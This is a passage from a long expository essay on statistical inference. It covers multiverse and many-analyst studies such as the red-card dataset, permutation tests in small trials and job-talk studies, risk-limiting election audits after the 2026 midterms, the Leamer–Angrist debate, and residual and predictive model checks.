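The share of specifications that give a given result therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides each choice. To turn that share into a probability, the researcher has to assign a probability to each model, as Bayesian model averaging requires. The curve also leaves out sampling uncertainty. All the regressions use the same 100 households, so if these households are unusual, the whole curve shifts.

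It is also difficult to decide which specifications belong on the list. An economist who wants the effect of income at a given floor area and insulation has no reason to drop either variable, so the results without them are not evidence of uncertainty about that effect. An economist who wants the total effect of income, including what happens because richer people buy larger and better insulated homes, should leave both variables out. The two effects happen to be the same here, but the two middle regressions, which keep one variable and drop the other, estimate neither effect.

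*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends first drawing causal graphs, diagrams that show which variables influence which others. The graphs determine which specifications can estimate the effect in question. Researchers then keep only the specifications that fit a graph they can argue for, and state how much of the spread in results comes from differences between the graphs. Applied to three well-known multiverses, this method upheld one verdict of fragility and reversed another. In the third, an instability that had attracted much attention came from specifications that the graphs did not justify.

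Poor specifications do particular harm when someone wants to discredit a result. Modrák (2026) argues in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt* that someone who dislikes a finding can use a multiverse to make it look uncertain, and mentions anecdotal evidence that this happened with precautions against COVID-19. He also thinks that researchers use multiverses to avoid responsibility for a conclusion, and his review of multiverse analyses published in 2025 tentatively supported this second claim. Modrák, who has used the method himself, proposes that readers judge a multiverse by its worst analysis and treat a large number of analyses as a weakness.

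This would remove the reward for padding a multiverse with bad specifications, since one indefensible regression would count against the whole analysis. But it could also encourage researchers to leave out reasonable specifications that a critic might attack, bringing back the selective reporting Leamer complained about. Readers would have to look for missing analyses as well as bad ones.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) advises researchers to use a multiverse to find the conditions under which a result holds, weakens or changes direction, instead of declaring the original finding wrong. This is close to Leamer's idea of reporting a mapping. It also suits the electricity example, where the economist learns much more from finding that the answer depends on treating floor area and insulation alike than from the proportion of positive estimates.

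### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

A researcher who lists specifications has to imagine what other analysts would do. Many-analyst studies show what they actually do by giving several teams the same data and the same question. In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked teams to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

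The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, chose their own methods, commented on one another's plans and then submitted final results.

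The teams used 21 different sets of covariates, the variables they adjusted for. Apart from the number of games, the player's position was the only covariate that more than half of them used. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect.

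These summary figures exaggerate the disagreement in some ways and understate it in others, as a selection of the teams' results shows:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49–1.60 |
| Multilevel and logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.01–1.05 |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77–2.13 |
| Logistic regression with clustered errors | 1.28 | 1.04–1.57 |
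| Dirichlet-process Bayesian clustering | 1.71 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11–78.66 |

The two teams with an odds ratio of 1.28 are on opposite sides of the split between 20 and 9. A team with an odds ratio of only 1.03 is among the 20. The highest estimate has an interval so wide that it is compatible with almost any effect. Nineteen of the 29 estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.5.

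The teams' intervals are harder to reconcile. One team's interval runs from 1.01 to 1.05 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72. If both teams were estimating the same quantity, at most one interval can contain the true value. Each interval was calculated on the assumption that its own model was correct, so a reader who saw only one could not tell from it that another model had given a very different result.

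Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other teams' ratings of their work explained the variation well. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later many-analyst study in epidemiology, mentions a reanalysis in which teams whose methods inspired more confidence in their peers had more similar results.

Stark thinks the whole exercise was misguided. A logistic regression assumes, for example, that a referee's decision to send off one player is independent of his decision to send off another, and that the probability of a red card depends only on the chosen covariates, in the form the equation specifies. Nobody gave a reason to believe that referees behave this way. Stark therefore regards a test of the skin-tone coefficient as a Type III error, and he is not surprised that teams who invented their models reached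 different answers. He adds that the rounds of feedback and revision would have made the stated significance levels wrong even if everything else had been sound.

This objection is strong against the teams' P-values and intervals, but weaker against their estimates when these are read as descriptions of the records. Counting is enough to show whether the darker-skinned players in these records received more red cards per game, and it does not require a random process. Most teams also adjusted the comparison for other variables, and the right adjustments depend on what the question means.

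The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue that the organisers never made the research question clear. They found at least four interpretations of it in the teams' reports. Some teams wanted the simple difference in red cards between darker and lighter players. Most were looking for discrimination, which is the difference that remains after allowing for factors such as a player's position. Others wanted the equation that best explained red cards, whatever variables it contained, and a few tried unusual methods to see what would happen.

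The interpretation affects which covariates make sense. Six teams adjusted for the number of goals a player had scored. This adjustment may help predict red cards, but a player who is sent off cannot score for the rest of the match, so red cards reduce goals. Adjusting for goals can therefore distort an estimate of discrimination.

Auspurg and Brüderl defined the question as one about discrimination, listed the covariates that could reasonably help to answer it, and ran all 486 resulting regressions. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the 29 teams' median of 1.31, and every estimate was above 1. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams.

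The contrast between 0.06 and 0.45 overstates how much a clear question reduces the spread of results. Without the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, the standard deviation for the other 27 teams is 0.18. The 486 regressions were also bound to resemble one another more than the work of separate teams, because two people produced them all by varying one plan and used the same type of regression throughout. Still, a clear question probably explains much of the remaining difference, since Auspurg and Brüderl found a standard deviation of 0.10 among the ten teams that were definitely investigating discrimination.

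They also warn that their consistent answer may be wrong. The records contain the number of games but not the minutes each player spent on the field, so none of the 486 regressions adjusts for those minutes. Adjusting for an unrecorded variable like this could make the effect statistically insignificant, even if the variable were only modestly correlated with both skin tone and red cards.

### Beyond one dataset

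A single study about soccer cannot show how much analysts usually disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They picked one claim from each study, and at least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data for each claim. Other researchers checked whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate.

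The reanalysts reached the same conclusion as the original study 74% of the time. Another 24% of the reanalyses found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes agreed less often. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d, which measures an effect in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20.

*Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a project in which more than 450 researchers took part. The average effect size was 0.73 in the original studies but 0.49 in the reanalyses. Because the reanalysts used the original data, the drop cannot be explained by a lucky first sample, as it might be if they had collected new data. The drop fits the idea that the original researchers tended to choose, or journals tended to publish, specifications that gave large effects, but it does not prove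 this. The reanalysts may have chosen methods that were less suited to the data than the original ones.

It is unclear how far Auspurg and Brüderl's explanation extends. Each reanalyst in the 2026 study had a specific published claim to test, and a quarter of the reanalyses still did not support that claim. In a study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams worked on the same question about immigration policy, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that Breznau and colleagues attributed 95% of the variation in results to decisions they could not identify. A clearer question would help, but there is no good reason to expect it to remove most of the disagreement in every field.

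Averaging the teams' estimates is not a simple solution either. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns that standard methods for combining studies assume each one contributes new data. Suppose 29 teams each report a standard error of 0.1. If their estimates were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.1/√29, or 0.019. But if the teams use the same data in almost the same way, its true standard error is still close to 0.1. The standard methods can measure how much the analysts differ, but their interval for the overall effect is likely to be much too narrow.

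Many-analyst studies also take a lot of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* estimates that Menkveld and colleagues' study of 164 finance teams used about 27 person-years of volunteer labour. AI agents can now do similar work much faster. In a pilot for the same paper, 150 agents tested six hypotheses on stock-market data, and the middle half of their estimates spanned up to 10.7% a year. The main study found that ten published papers differed widely in robustness. Wherever an alternative specification overturned a conclusion, a separate check had rated that specification as valid.

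*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gives every agent the same data, hypothesis and precisely defined quantity to estimate, and varies the language model and the wording of the prompt. This allows controlled experiments on why analysts disagree, including experiments with the soccer data. The spread among agents may still not match the spread among people. Agents that share a language model may tend to make the same choices, and a choice they all make adds nothing to the spread, even if it is wrong.

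## Inference that rests on how the data were collected

In design-based inference, the probabilities come only from randomization that somebody carried out, so the researcher, unlike the 29 teams in the soccer study, does not have to invent an account of how chance produced the data. Stark accepts these probabilities, provided that the analysis follows the randomization and the study has adequate controls.

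### Seventy ways to treat eight patients

Suppose a researcher tests a drug on eight people with severe migraine. The researcher puts their names in a hat and draws four to take the drug, and the other four take a placebo. Over the next three months the treated patients have 9, 11, 12 and 16 days without a headache, and the controls have 2, 4, 5 and 7.

Most researchers would use Student's t-test, which divides the difference between the group averages (7.5 days) by its estimated standard error (1.8). The result, 4.16, gives a one-sided P-value (counting only differences in the drug's favour) of 0.003.

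That P-value describes an imagined study in which both groups are independent samples from one normal population. In the real trial, nobody sampled a population, and the groups are dependent because assigning a patient to the drug removes that patient from the placebo group. Stark calls the t-test a Type III error here because it tests whether eight numbers could be independent draws from one normal distribution, when the researcher wanted to know whether the drug works.

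A permutation test uses the draw from the hat instead. If the drug does nothing for anyone, each patient would have had the same number of headache-free days in either group, so the eight numbers are fixed and only the draw was random. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to draw four names from eight, all equally likely. Only one puts the four best results, which total 48 days, in the drug group, so the one-sided P-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If the patient with 7 days had been on the drug and the patient with 9 on the placebo, the drug group's total would have been 46. Two of the 70 draws give a total at least that high, so the P-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029.

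None of this requires a normal distribution. Fisher made this point in 1935 and held that "the physical act of randomization" was necessary for any test of significance to be valid.

In a small trial, the choice between the t-test and the permutation test can matter a good deal. If the treated patient with the best result had gone 60 days without a headache instead of 16, the drug would look better, but the t-test's P-value would rise from 0.003 to 0.09 because the extreme result inflates the estimated standard error. The permutation P-value would still be 1/70. Stark acknowledges that the two tests usually give similar P-values in large trials, so his objection there is more to the hypothesis being tested than to the P-value.

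The permutation test also gives an interval for the drug's effect. Suppose the drug adds the same number of days, d, for every patient. Subtracting d from the treated patients' results gives what they would have been on the placebo, and the researcher can run the test on the adjusted numbers. For any d below 2, all four adjusted results still exceed all the controls, so the test rejects that d with a P-value of 1/70. The researcher can report an effect of at least 2 days, using a method with coverage of 69/70, or 98.6%.

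This interval requires the extra assumption that the drug helps everyone equally. The test doesn't require it, but its error rate of 1/70 is exact only under the hypothesis that the drug affects nobody. If the drug helped some patients and harmed others, its average effect could be zero, but that error rate would not apply.

### Shuffling the labels on job talks

Candidates for university posts usually present their research to the department, and the audience can interrupt. In *Gender in Engineering Departments*, Blair-Loy and colleagues (2017) studied videos of 119 such talks, 41 by women and 78 by men, at two American universities. Before the formal question period, women received an average of 2.9 more questions than men, with a standard error of 2.4. None of the simple differences in averages was statistically significant.

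Blair-Loy and colleagues then fitted a zero-inflated negative binomial regression, which is related to the consultant's model of bird deaths. In this model, the toss of a biased coin determines whether a talk gets no questions. If it can get some, a second coin is tossed until it has landed heads a set number of times, and the number of tosses is the number of questions. A formula links the coins to the speaker's gender and other characteristics. The coefficient of gender in the second part of the model was significant at the 5% level for follow-up questions and at the 10% level for all questions.

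*Look who's talking* (Glazer, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which Stark co-wrote, objects that the P-values assume audiences behave like these coins. It also objects to judging the gender difference by the second part of the model alone. Suppose 50 men receive 5 questions each, one woman receives 50 and the other 49 women receive none. The average woman receives one question and the average man five, but the second part would show women receiving more.

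For their own study they used 156 talks given in five departments at the University of California, Berkeley, between 2013 and 2019. Two students annotated each video independently and a third resolved their disagreements. The test statistic was the difference between the median woman and the median man. To find its distribution, a computer shuffled the gender labels among the speakers 10,000 times, keeping the number of women in each department fixed. The P-value is the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one, after adding 1 to both the number of such shuffles and the total number of shuffles.

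The table shows two of their thirteen measures for entire talks. A positive difference means the median was higher for women. An acknowledged question is one that the speaker paused to take.

| Department | Talks | Difference in time on questions | P-value | Difference in acknowledged questions | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 31 | 43 seconds | 0.36 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 65 | 37 seconds | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
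| Industrial engineering | 8 | 117 seconds | 0.50 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Mechanical engineering | 35 | 31 seconds | 0.33 | −5 | 0.97 |
| Physics | 17 | 0 | 0.64 | −2 | 1 |

The smallest P-value across the thirteen measures was 0.14. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the differences are neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter.

The second half of that conclusion deserves more weight than the first, because separate tests in small departments have little power. Industrial engineering had eight speakers, three of them women, and a gap of seven questions there still gives a P-value of 0.37. The time differences also all favour men or are zero. But combining the five P-values for time by Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms, gives a P-value of about 0.41, so pooling the departments does not reveal an effect either.

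Glazer and colleagues applied both methods to one statistic, the gender coefficient for attempted interruptions in the regression model fitted to their own data. The model's formulas gave a P-value of 0.002. When they shuffled the labels within departments and refitted the model each time, the P-value was 0.04, which is not significant after allowing for the five outcomes they tested. The data and the coefficient were the same, so the twentyfold difference came from the model's assumptions about chance.

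They also replaced gender with something that should not matter, whether the speaker's first name has an even or odd number of letters. The model gave P-values of 0.04 and 0.05 for two of the five outcomes. Shuffling gave 0.05 and 0.11 for the same two outcomes, so this is weaker evidence against the model than it appears. Name length may have been associated with the questions by chance.

Shuffling also has a weakness in this study, because gender was not randomly assigned to the speakers. The hypothesis is that the gender labels "might as well have been assigned at random". By Stark's own standards that is a metaphor, though a much simpler one than the two coins. If women gave more of their talks in years when a department was trying to be polite, the shuffles would not reproduce that pattern, and the test could miss a real difference or find a spurious one. Glazer and colleagues acknowledge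 that they had too few talks to compare speakers within the same year.

The question remains open outside Berkeley. For *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars*, Dupas, Handlan and colleagues (2026) collected data on thousands of seminars, job talks and conference presentations in economics, using both audio-processing software and human judges. Within a seminar series, women were interrupted more than men, including in negative ways and in mid-sentence, and the difference persisted after adjusting for the speaker, the paper and the audience. These adjustments depend on a model, but the sample is far larger than Berkeley's, and economists may well behave differently from engineers. Interruptions are also not always a sign of hostility. In Berkeley's civil engineering department, candidates who got an offer had typically faced more questions than those who did not.

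### Auditing an election with dice

Stark introduced risk-limiting audits in 2008 to check whether the reported winner of a machine-counted election really won. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye. If the sample provides strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and they may have to count every ballot by hand.

The risk limit caps the probability that the audit confirms a wrong outcome. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) points out that always counting every ballot by hand would satisfy any risk limit. The statistical problem is to stop early when the reported outcome is right.

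*RiLACS* (2021) explains the framework, called SHANGRLA, that turns this into a hypothesis test. Each ballot for Alice gets a value of 1, each ballot for Bob gets 0, and each ballot without a valid vote gets 1/2. Alice won if the average over all the ballots is more than 1/2. The auditors test the hypothesis that the average is at most 1/2, and rejecting it is positive evidence that she won.

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 70% to 30%, and the risk limit is 10%. BRAVO, an early and simple method, starts with a score of 1. For each ballot drawn, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 if the vote is for Alice and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if it is for Bob, then returns the ballot to the pile. The audit confirms the result when the score reaches 1/0.10, or 10:

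| Ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Alice | Alice | Bob | Alice | Alice | Alice | Bob | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Score | 1.40 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 1.94 | 2.71 | 3.79 | 5.31 | 7.44 | 10.41 |

To see why the risk is at most 10%, suppose the election was really a tie. Each draw is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.4 or 0.6, which average to 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. No strategy for quitting can raise the gambler's average above $1, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. If Bob actually won, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

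This argument allows the auditor to check the score after every ballot. With an ordinary 5% test, stopping at the first significant result would raise the error rate, as it does in a specification search. It also doesn't matter whether a software fault, a careless clerk or a hacker caused a wrong report, because the calculation uses only the paper ballots and the random draw.

The reported 70% sets the multipliers, but the risk limit holds even if that figure is wrong. A bad model used this way wastes effort without creating false confidence. If Alice did get 70%, the audit takes about 30 ballots on average. If she got 52%, the score will tend to shrink, and the officials will probably have to count every ballot by hand to confirm that she won.

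Close elections need larger samples. Confirming a correctly reported result of 52% to 48% takes a sample of about 2,900 ballots on average, and this number hardly depends on how many people voted.

American states used these audits heavily after the November 2026 midterm elections. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes the first statewide audit in Texas, which officials began by rolling 20 ten-sided dice to select the ballots. The audited contests included a Senate race with a reported margin of 12 percentage points. In a two-candidate race with that margin, BRAVO would need about 330 ballots on average at a 10% risk limit. *Georgia election 2026* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports that Georgia began a record 20 audits, also with dice. *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (Focal News, 2026) reports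 that Colorado's audit found no discrepancies.

Georgia officials announced a 99.98% match with the reported results after counting more than a million ballots by hand, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The match rate is easy to understand, but it is not the risk limit. If 0.02% of votes had gone to the wrong one of two candidates, the margin would be off by at most 0.04 percentage points, which could change the outcome only in a very close contest.

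Radcliffe quotes two critics of the Texas audit. The former television correspondent Lara Logan called it "worse than useless" because it examines only a fraction of the votes, and the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "A dice roll is not an audit." They are mistaken about sampling, because random selection is what makes the probability calculation valid. Their other demands concern matters that the sample cannot settle. Logan wanted officials to check voters' eligibility, but a ballot does not show whether the person who cast it was eligible. Oltmann wanted the records of who had custody of the ballots. If someone had replaced or removed ballots before the draw, an audit could correctly confirm the result for the altered set of ballots.

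The cap on risk also assumes that officials keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. Radcliffe reports that Texas law allows a full hand recount "if necessary". If officials could stop after a disappointing sample and let the reported result stand, the cap would no longer hold.

Recent theory extends the audits to harder cases. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) builds on Stark's ALPHA test, a more flexible relative of BRAVO that also works when officials draw whole batches of ballots. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) covers elections in which voters rank candidates to fill several seats. Auditors compare paper ballots with the machine's record of each one, and they need a hypothesis whose rejection guarantees that every reported winner is correct. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits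 from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) concerns ballot manifests, the inventories from which officials usually draw their samples.

### Dropouts, unused pills and unlucky draws

Complete data are harder to get from people than from paper records. Suppose the treated migraine patient with 9 headache-free days had left the trial and the result was unknown. Analysing the other seven patients as if this one had never been included would be risky, because people may leave when a drug makes them worse. A cautious researcher can fill in the least favourable value, zero. The treated total then falls to 39, eight of the 70 draws give a total at least that high, and the P-value rises from 0.014 to 0.11. This one dropout among eight patients makes the result inconclusive unless the researcher assumes something about why the patient left.

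When some patients don't take the drug they are assigned, comparing the groups formed by the lottery measures the effect of being offered the drug. Suppose a drug adds 10 headache-free days for anyone who takes it, but half the patients drawn for it don't take it. Comparing those who took the drug with everyone else would mean comparing groups the lottery didn't form, and careful people may both take their pills and have fewer headaches anyway. Comparing the groups as drawn keeps the permutation test valid, but the difference is then about 5 days. Dividing 5 by the proportion who took the drug, one half, recovers the 10 days if the offer does nothing for people who ignore it and nobody in the other group obtains the drug, but the lottery doesn't guarantee either condition.

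Even in a trial without these problems, chance can produce a misleading allocation. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer imagines a random draw that happens to put fertilizer on all the plots under trees and on none of the others. He argues that this experiment is exactly the same as one in which nature made that allocation. Economists call the randomized estimate unbiased, meaning only that its errors would balance out over many repetitions. Leamer compares this to justice being done "on the average" by a lawyer who lost cases he should have won when he was young and won cases he should have lost when he was old.

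If four of eight plots are shaded and four plots are drawn at random for fertilizer, the chance of drawing exactly the shaded ones is 1/70. The permutation P-value allows for such accidents in advance, but that is of little help to a farmer who can see that one has happened. A better plan is to draw two of the shaded plots and two of the sunny ones. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to do this, all balanced for shade, and the smallest possible P-value becomes 1/36. This works only for influences that the researcher knows about before the draw. Leamer grants that randomization will probably mix the other influences adequately, and that this is more likely with many plots.

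Leamer also doubts that anyone randomizes perfectly. In his story, a technician carries a calculator into the fields to generate random numbers. It overheats in the sun and produces large numbers, which mean no fertilizer. In the shade it produces small numbers, which mean fertilizer. Leamer admits this is fanciful, but a reader who thinks it possible can no longer set the misspecification uncertainty, M, to exactly zero. He concludes that experiments and natural comparisons differ only in degree.

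The difference in degree can still be very large. Rolling dice in public almost entirely rules out the hot calculator, and Leamer himself says that M is small enough to treat as zero in many experiments but very rarely outside them.

### The argument over better design

In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (2010) agreed with Leamer that the econometrics of the early 1980s had deserved little trust, but thought it had since improved greatly. They gave most of the credit to better research design and little to the sensitivity analysis Leamer had recommended. One of their examples was an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned thousands of young children to small or ordinary classes. Those in small classes scored higher on tests.

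They gave similar credit to natural experiments, in which some rule or accident assigns people to groups much as a lottery would. Israeli schools, for example, had a maximum class size of 40. A school with 40 pupils in a year group could teach them in one class, while a school with 41 needed two classes of about 20. If the two schools are otherwise alike, comparing them shows the effect of class size. Angrist and Victor Lavy used this rule in 1999 and found that smaller classes raised test scores.

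The inference depends heavily on that "if", because nobody drew lots to decide which school had the extra pupil. Angrist, Lavy and two colleagues returned to the rule in *Maimonides' Rule Redux* (2019), with larger samples from later years. They found no effect of class size, and signs that enrolment figures near the cut-offs had been manipulated. Their willingness to publish this reflects well on the design-based approach, whose crucial assumption is specific enough to check. The findings also show how much even a celebrated design can depend on such an assumption.

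Leamer's reply, *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia* (2010), takes its title from an imaginary land of unlimited data that economists never reach. He welcomed better designs but denied that they dispose of doubt about the model. His main argument concerns influences that change the size of the effect. Suppose the benefit of fertilizer depends on light:

effect of fertilizer = β + δL

A randomized experiment estimates β plus the product of δ and the average light on the experimental plots. Suppose a kilogram of fertilizer yields 5 extra kilograms of grain in complete shade and 25 in full sun, and the effect rises linearly with light. An experiment on plots with 80% of full sun will find an effect of 21 kilograms, but a farmer whose land gets 30% will see an effect of 11. Adding plots or improving the randomization would only make the estimate of 21 more precise. To predict the effect on the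 farmer's land, someone has to suspect that light matters, measure it and model how the effect varies with it.

Angrist and Pischke accepted that any estimate belongs to a particular time and place, and expected general knowledge to come from many well-designed studies. This is reasonable where such studies exist. A dozen fertilizer trials under different conditions would reveal the role of light without anyone guessing it beforehand. But combining them to predict the yield on a new farm again requires a model of how farms differ, so Leamer is right that the doubt returns when someone wants to use a result elsewhere. Angrist and Pischke have the better case about the original estimate, because an economist with a lottery to analyse can find out whether fertilizer worked on the trial plots without Leamer's five imaginary researchers.

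Many questions will never be studied with a lottery, including whether executions deter murder, because no state will choose at random whom to execute. For evidence on that question, Angrist and Pischke turned to John Donohue and Justin Wolfers (2005), who compared murder rates in the United States and Canada. Canada carried out its last execution in 1962, while the United States stopped for several years and then resumed. The two murder rates nevertheless rose and fell together, which is hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect. The comparison is simpler than Leamer's 1950 regressions and easier to criticise. It assumes that, apart from the effect of executions, the two countries' murder rates would have followed similar paths. That assumption is not supported by randomization, but data from years when both countries had the same policy provide a partial check.

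## Checking a model against the data, and what a passed check shows

An analyst can partly check any statistical model by choosing a feature of the data, working out what the model predicts for it, and seeing whether the observed value would be unusual if the model were right. The choice of feature determines which faults the check can find. Spanos (2023), in *Statistical Model Validation*, shows exam scores that look like independent draws when plotted in alphabetical order of the students' names. When he plots the same scores by seat, they rise and fall in irregular waves, a sign that neighbours had copied from each other.

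### Larvae in clusters

Neyman once modelled the number of moth larvae on each plot of a field with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that each larva arrives independently of the others. Mayo (2018), in *Tour IV More Auditing*, retells the story. Some invented counts for 100 plots, with an average of one larva per plot, show how Karl Pearson's goodness-of-fit test (1900) would assess that model:

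| Larvae on the plot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots the model predicts | 36.8 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Plots observed | 55 | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| (observed − predicted)² / predicted | 9.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The last row adds up to 26.6. If the Poisson model were right, a total that large would occur less than once in 100,000 datasets.

The pattern of the misfit is more useful than the P-value. There are too many empty plots and too many crowded ones, which suggests that larvae come in groups. In Neyman's case, an expert on larvae, Dr Beall, explained that moths lay their eggs in batches and the larvae crawl too slowly to spread out. Neyman then devised a distribution that allowed for the batches. He knew it was still wrong in detail, but it was good enough for his work on pest control.

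Pearson's test does not use the plots' locations. If all the crowded plots lay along one hedge, the total would still be 26.6, and the analyst would need a map to see the pattern.

### A precise slope on the wrong curve

For a regression, the usual check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the observed values and the fitted ones. Suppose Leamer's farmer now tries five doses of fertilizer on 20 plots each, and yields on plots with the same dose have a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes. The farmer fits a straight line:

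| Dose in kilograms | Average yield in tonnes | Yield on the fitted line | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 4.250 | −0.250 |
| 25 | 4.875 | 4.750 | +0.125 |
| 50 | 5.500 | 5.250 | +0.250 |
| 75 | 5.875 | 5.750 | +0.125 |
| 100 | 6.000 | 6.250 | −0.250 |

The slope is 0.020 tonnes per kilogram with a standard error of 0.001, so it is 19 standard errors from zero. The line accounts for 79% of the variation in yield. By these measures the fertilizer's effect looks very well determined.

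The residuals show that the line is wrong. They are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, and the largest are almost four times 0.067, the standard error of an average. If the farmer adds the square of the dose to the equation, its coefficient is seven standard errors from zero. Relying on the line would be expensive, because at the earlier prices the farmer would buy as much fertilizer as possible, while on the curve the most profitable dose is 87.5 kilograms and yields fall above 100.

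A misfit is not always worth repairing. Davison, Koch and Koh describe a sensible routine in which the analyst looks at graphs first, adds a formal test if the graphs are inconclusive, and then judges how much the misfit affects the conclusions and whether dealing with it is worth the effort.

Researchers can also easily choose the wrong repair. Mayo describes a regression that Spanos showed her, in which a secret variable accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the population of the United States between 1955 and 1989. The residuals changed direction too seldom, forming 18 unbroken runs of rises or falls, about 2.1 standard errors below the average of 23 expected from independent errors. Another test showed that errors carried over from one year to the next. Spanos calls it "the kind of cure that kills the patient" when economists respond, as they often do, by keeping the equation and adding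 a term for the carry-over.

The secret variable was the number of pairs of shoes that Spanos's grandmother owned. The main fault was that both variables rose steadily over the period. Once Spanos included a time trend and the two previous years' values in the model, the number of shoes added nothing detectable (P = 0.82).

Ignoring such a trend can ruin a test. In simulations that Spanos reports, a variable had a true effect of 0.5, but the fitted equation left out a trend. The estimated effect averaged 1.96 with 50 observations and 1.99 with 100, and a 5% test rejected the true value every time. The equation's R² rose from 0.979 to 0.995 with the larger sample.

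### Checks that include the prior

A Bayesian model also predicts data, and George Box proposed in 1980 that analysts test those predictions. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset with that value, and repeats this many times. If the real data are unusual among the simulated datasets, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or both.

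The first analyst at the waterworks had a prior for the nitrate level centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 4, and the average of 25 readings had a standard error of 2. Before seeing the data, this analyst should expect an average near 50, give or take √(4² + 2²), or 4.47. The actual average of 54 is unremarkable, but an average of 62 or more would have a probability of only 0.004. Such a high average could come from a badly calibrated instrument, an overconfident prior or unusually dirty water, and the check would not show which.

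A posterior predictive check updates the prior first and then simulates new datasets from the updated model. Many analysts prefer it because it also works with very vague priors, which make almost any data look possible beforehand. But it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. After an observed average of 62, the updated distribution for the nitrate level is centred on 59.6. Simulated averages have the same centre and a standard deviation of 2.68, and 19% of them are 62 or more. The same surprising average now looks ordinary because the update moved the model towards it.

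This is why posterior predictive P-values tend to cluster near one half. If the waterworks' prior and likelihood are both right, 95% of the P-values for the average lie between 0.26 and 0.74. A value below 0.05 turns up in about one dataset in 2.5 million, compared with one in 20 for an ordinary test of a correct model. With an extremely vague prior, every P-value for the average would be almost exactly 0.5.

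A middling posterior predictive P-value is therefore very weak support for the model, and a small one is stronger evidence against it than it appears. Analysts can correct for this by simulating many datasets from the full model, including the prior, and calculating the P-value for each. For the average of 62, only 0.4% of the simulated P-values would be as low as 0.19, which agrees with the prior predictive check.

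It is often better to check a feature that the fitting does not adjust. The waterworks model fixes the standard deviation of single readings at 10, so updating the nitrate level cannot accommodate readings that scatter too widely. If the 25 readings had a standard deviation of 14, the posterior predictive P-value would be 0.003, with the same meaning as in an ordinary test. A defender of posterior checks can reasonably say that a model which reproduces the average is adequate for describing that aspect of the readings, but reproducing the average does not show whether the calibration was sound.

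### What a pass leaves open

After adding the squared term, the farmer finds no pattern in the residuals. But the following curve, which levels off and never falls, also comes within 0.06 tonnes of all five average yields:

yield = 6.34 − 2.35 × 0.6^(F/25)

Even if the quadratic curve is the true one, a 5% test of this rival on 100 plots would reject the rival only about one time in six. The most profitable dose is 87.5 kilograms under the quadratic curve and 111 under the rival, and at 200 kilograms they predict yields of 4.0 and 6.3 tonnes. Data from plots at 200 kilograms would settle the choice between the curves in a way that another look at the residuals would not.

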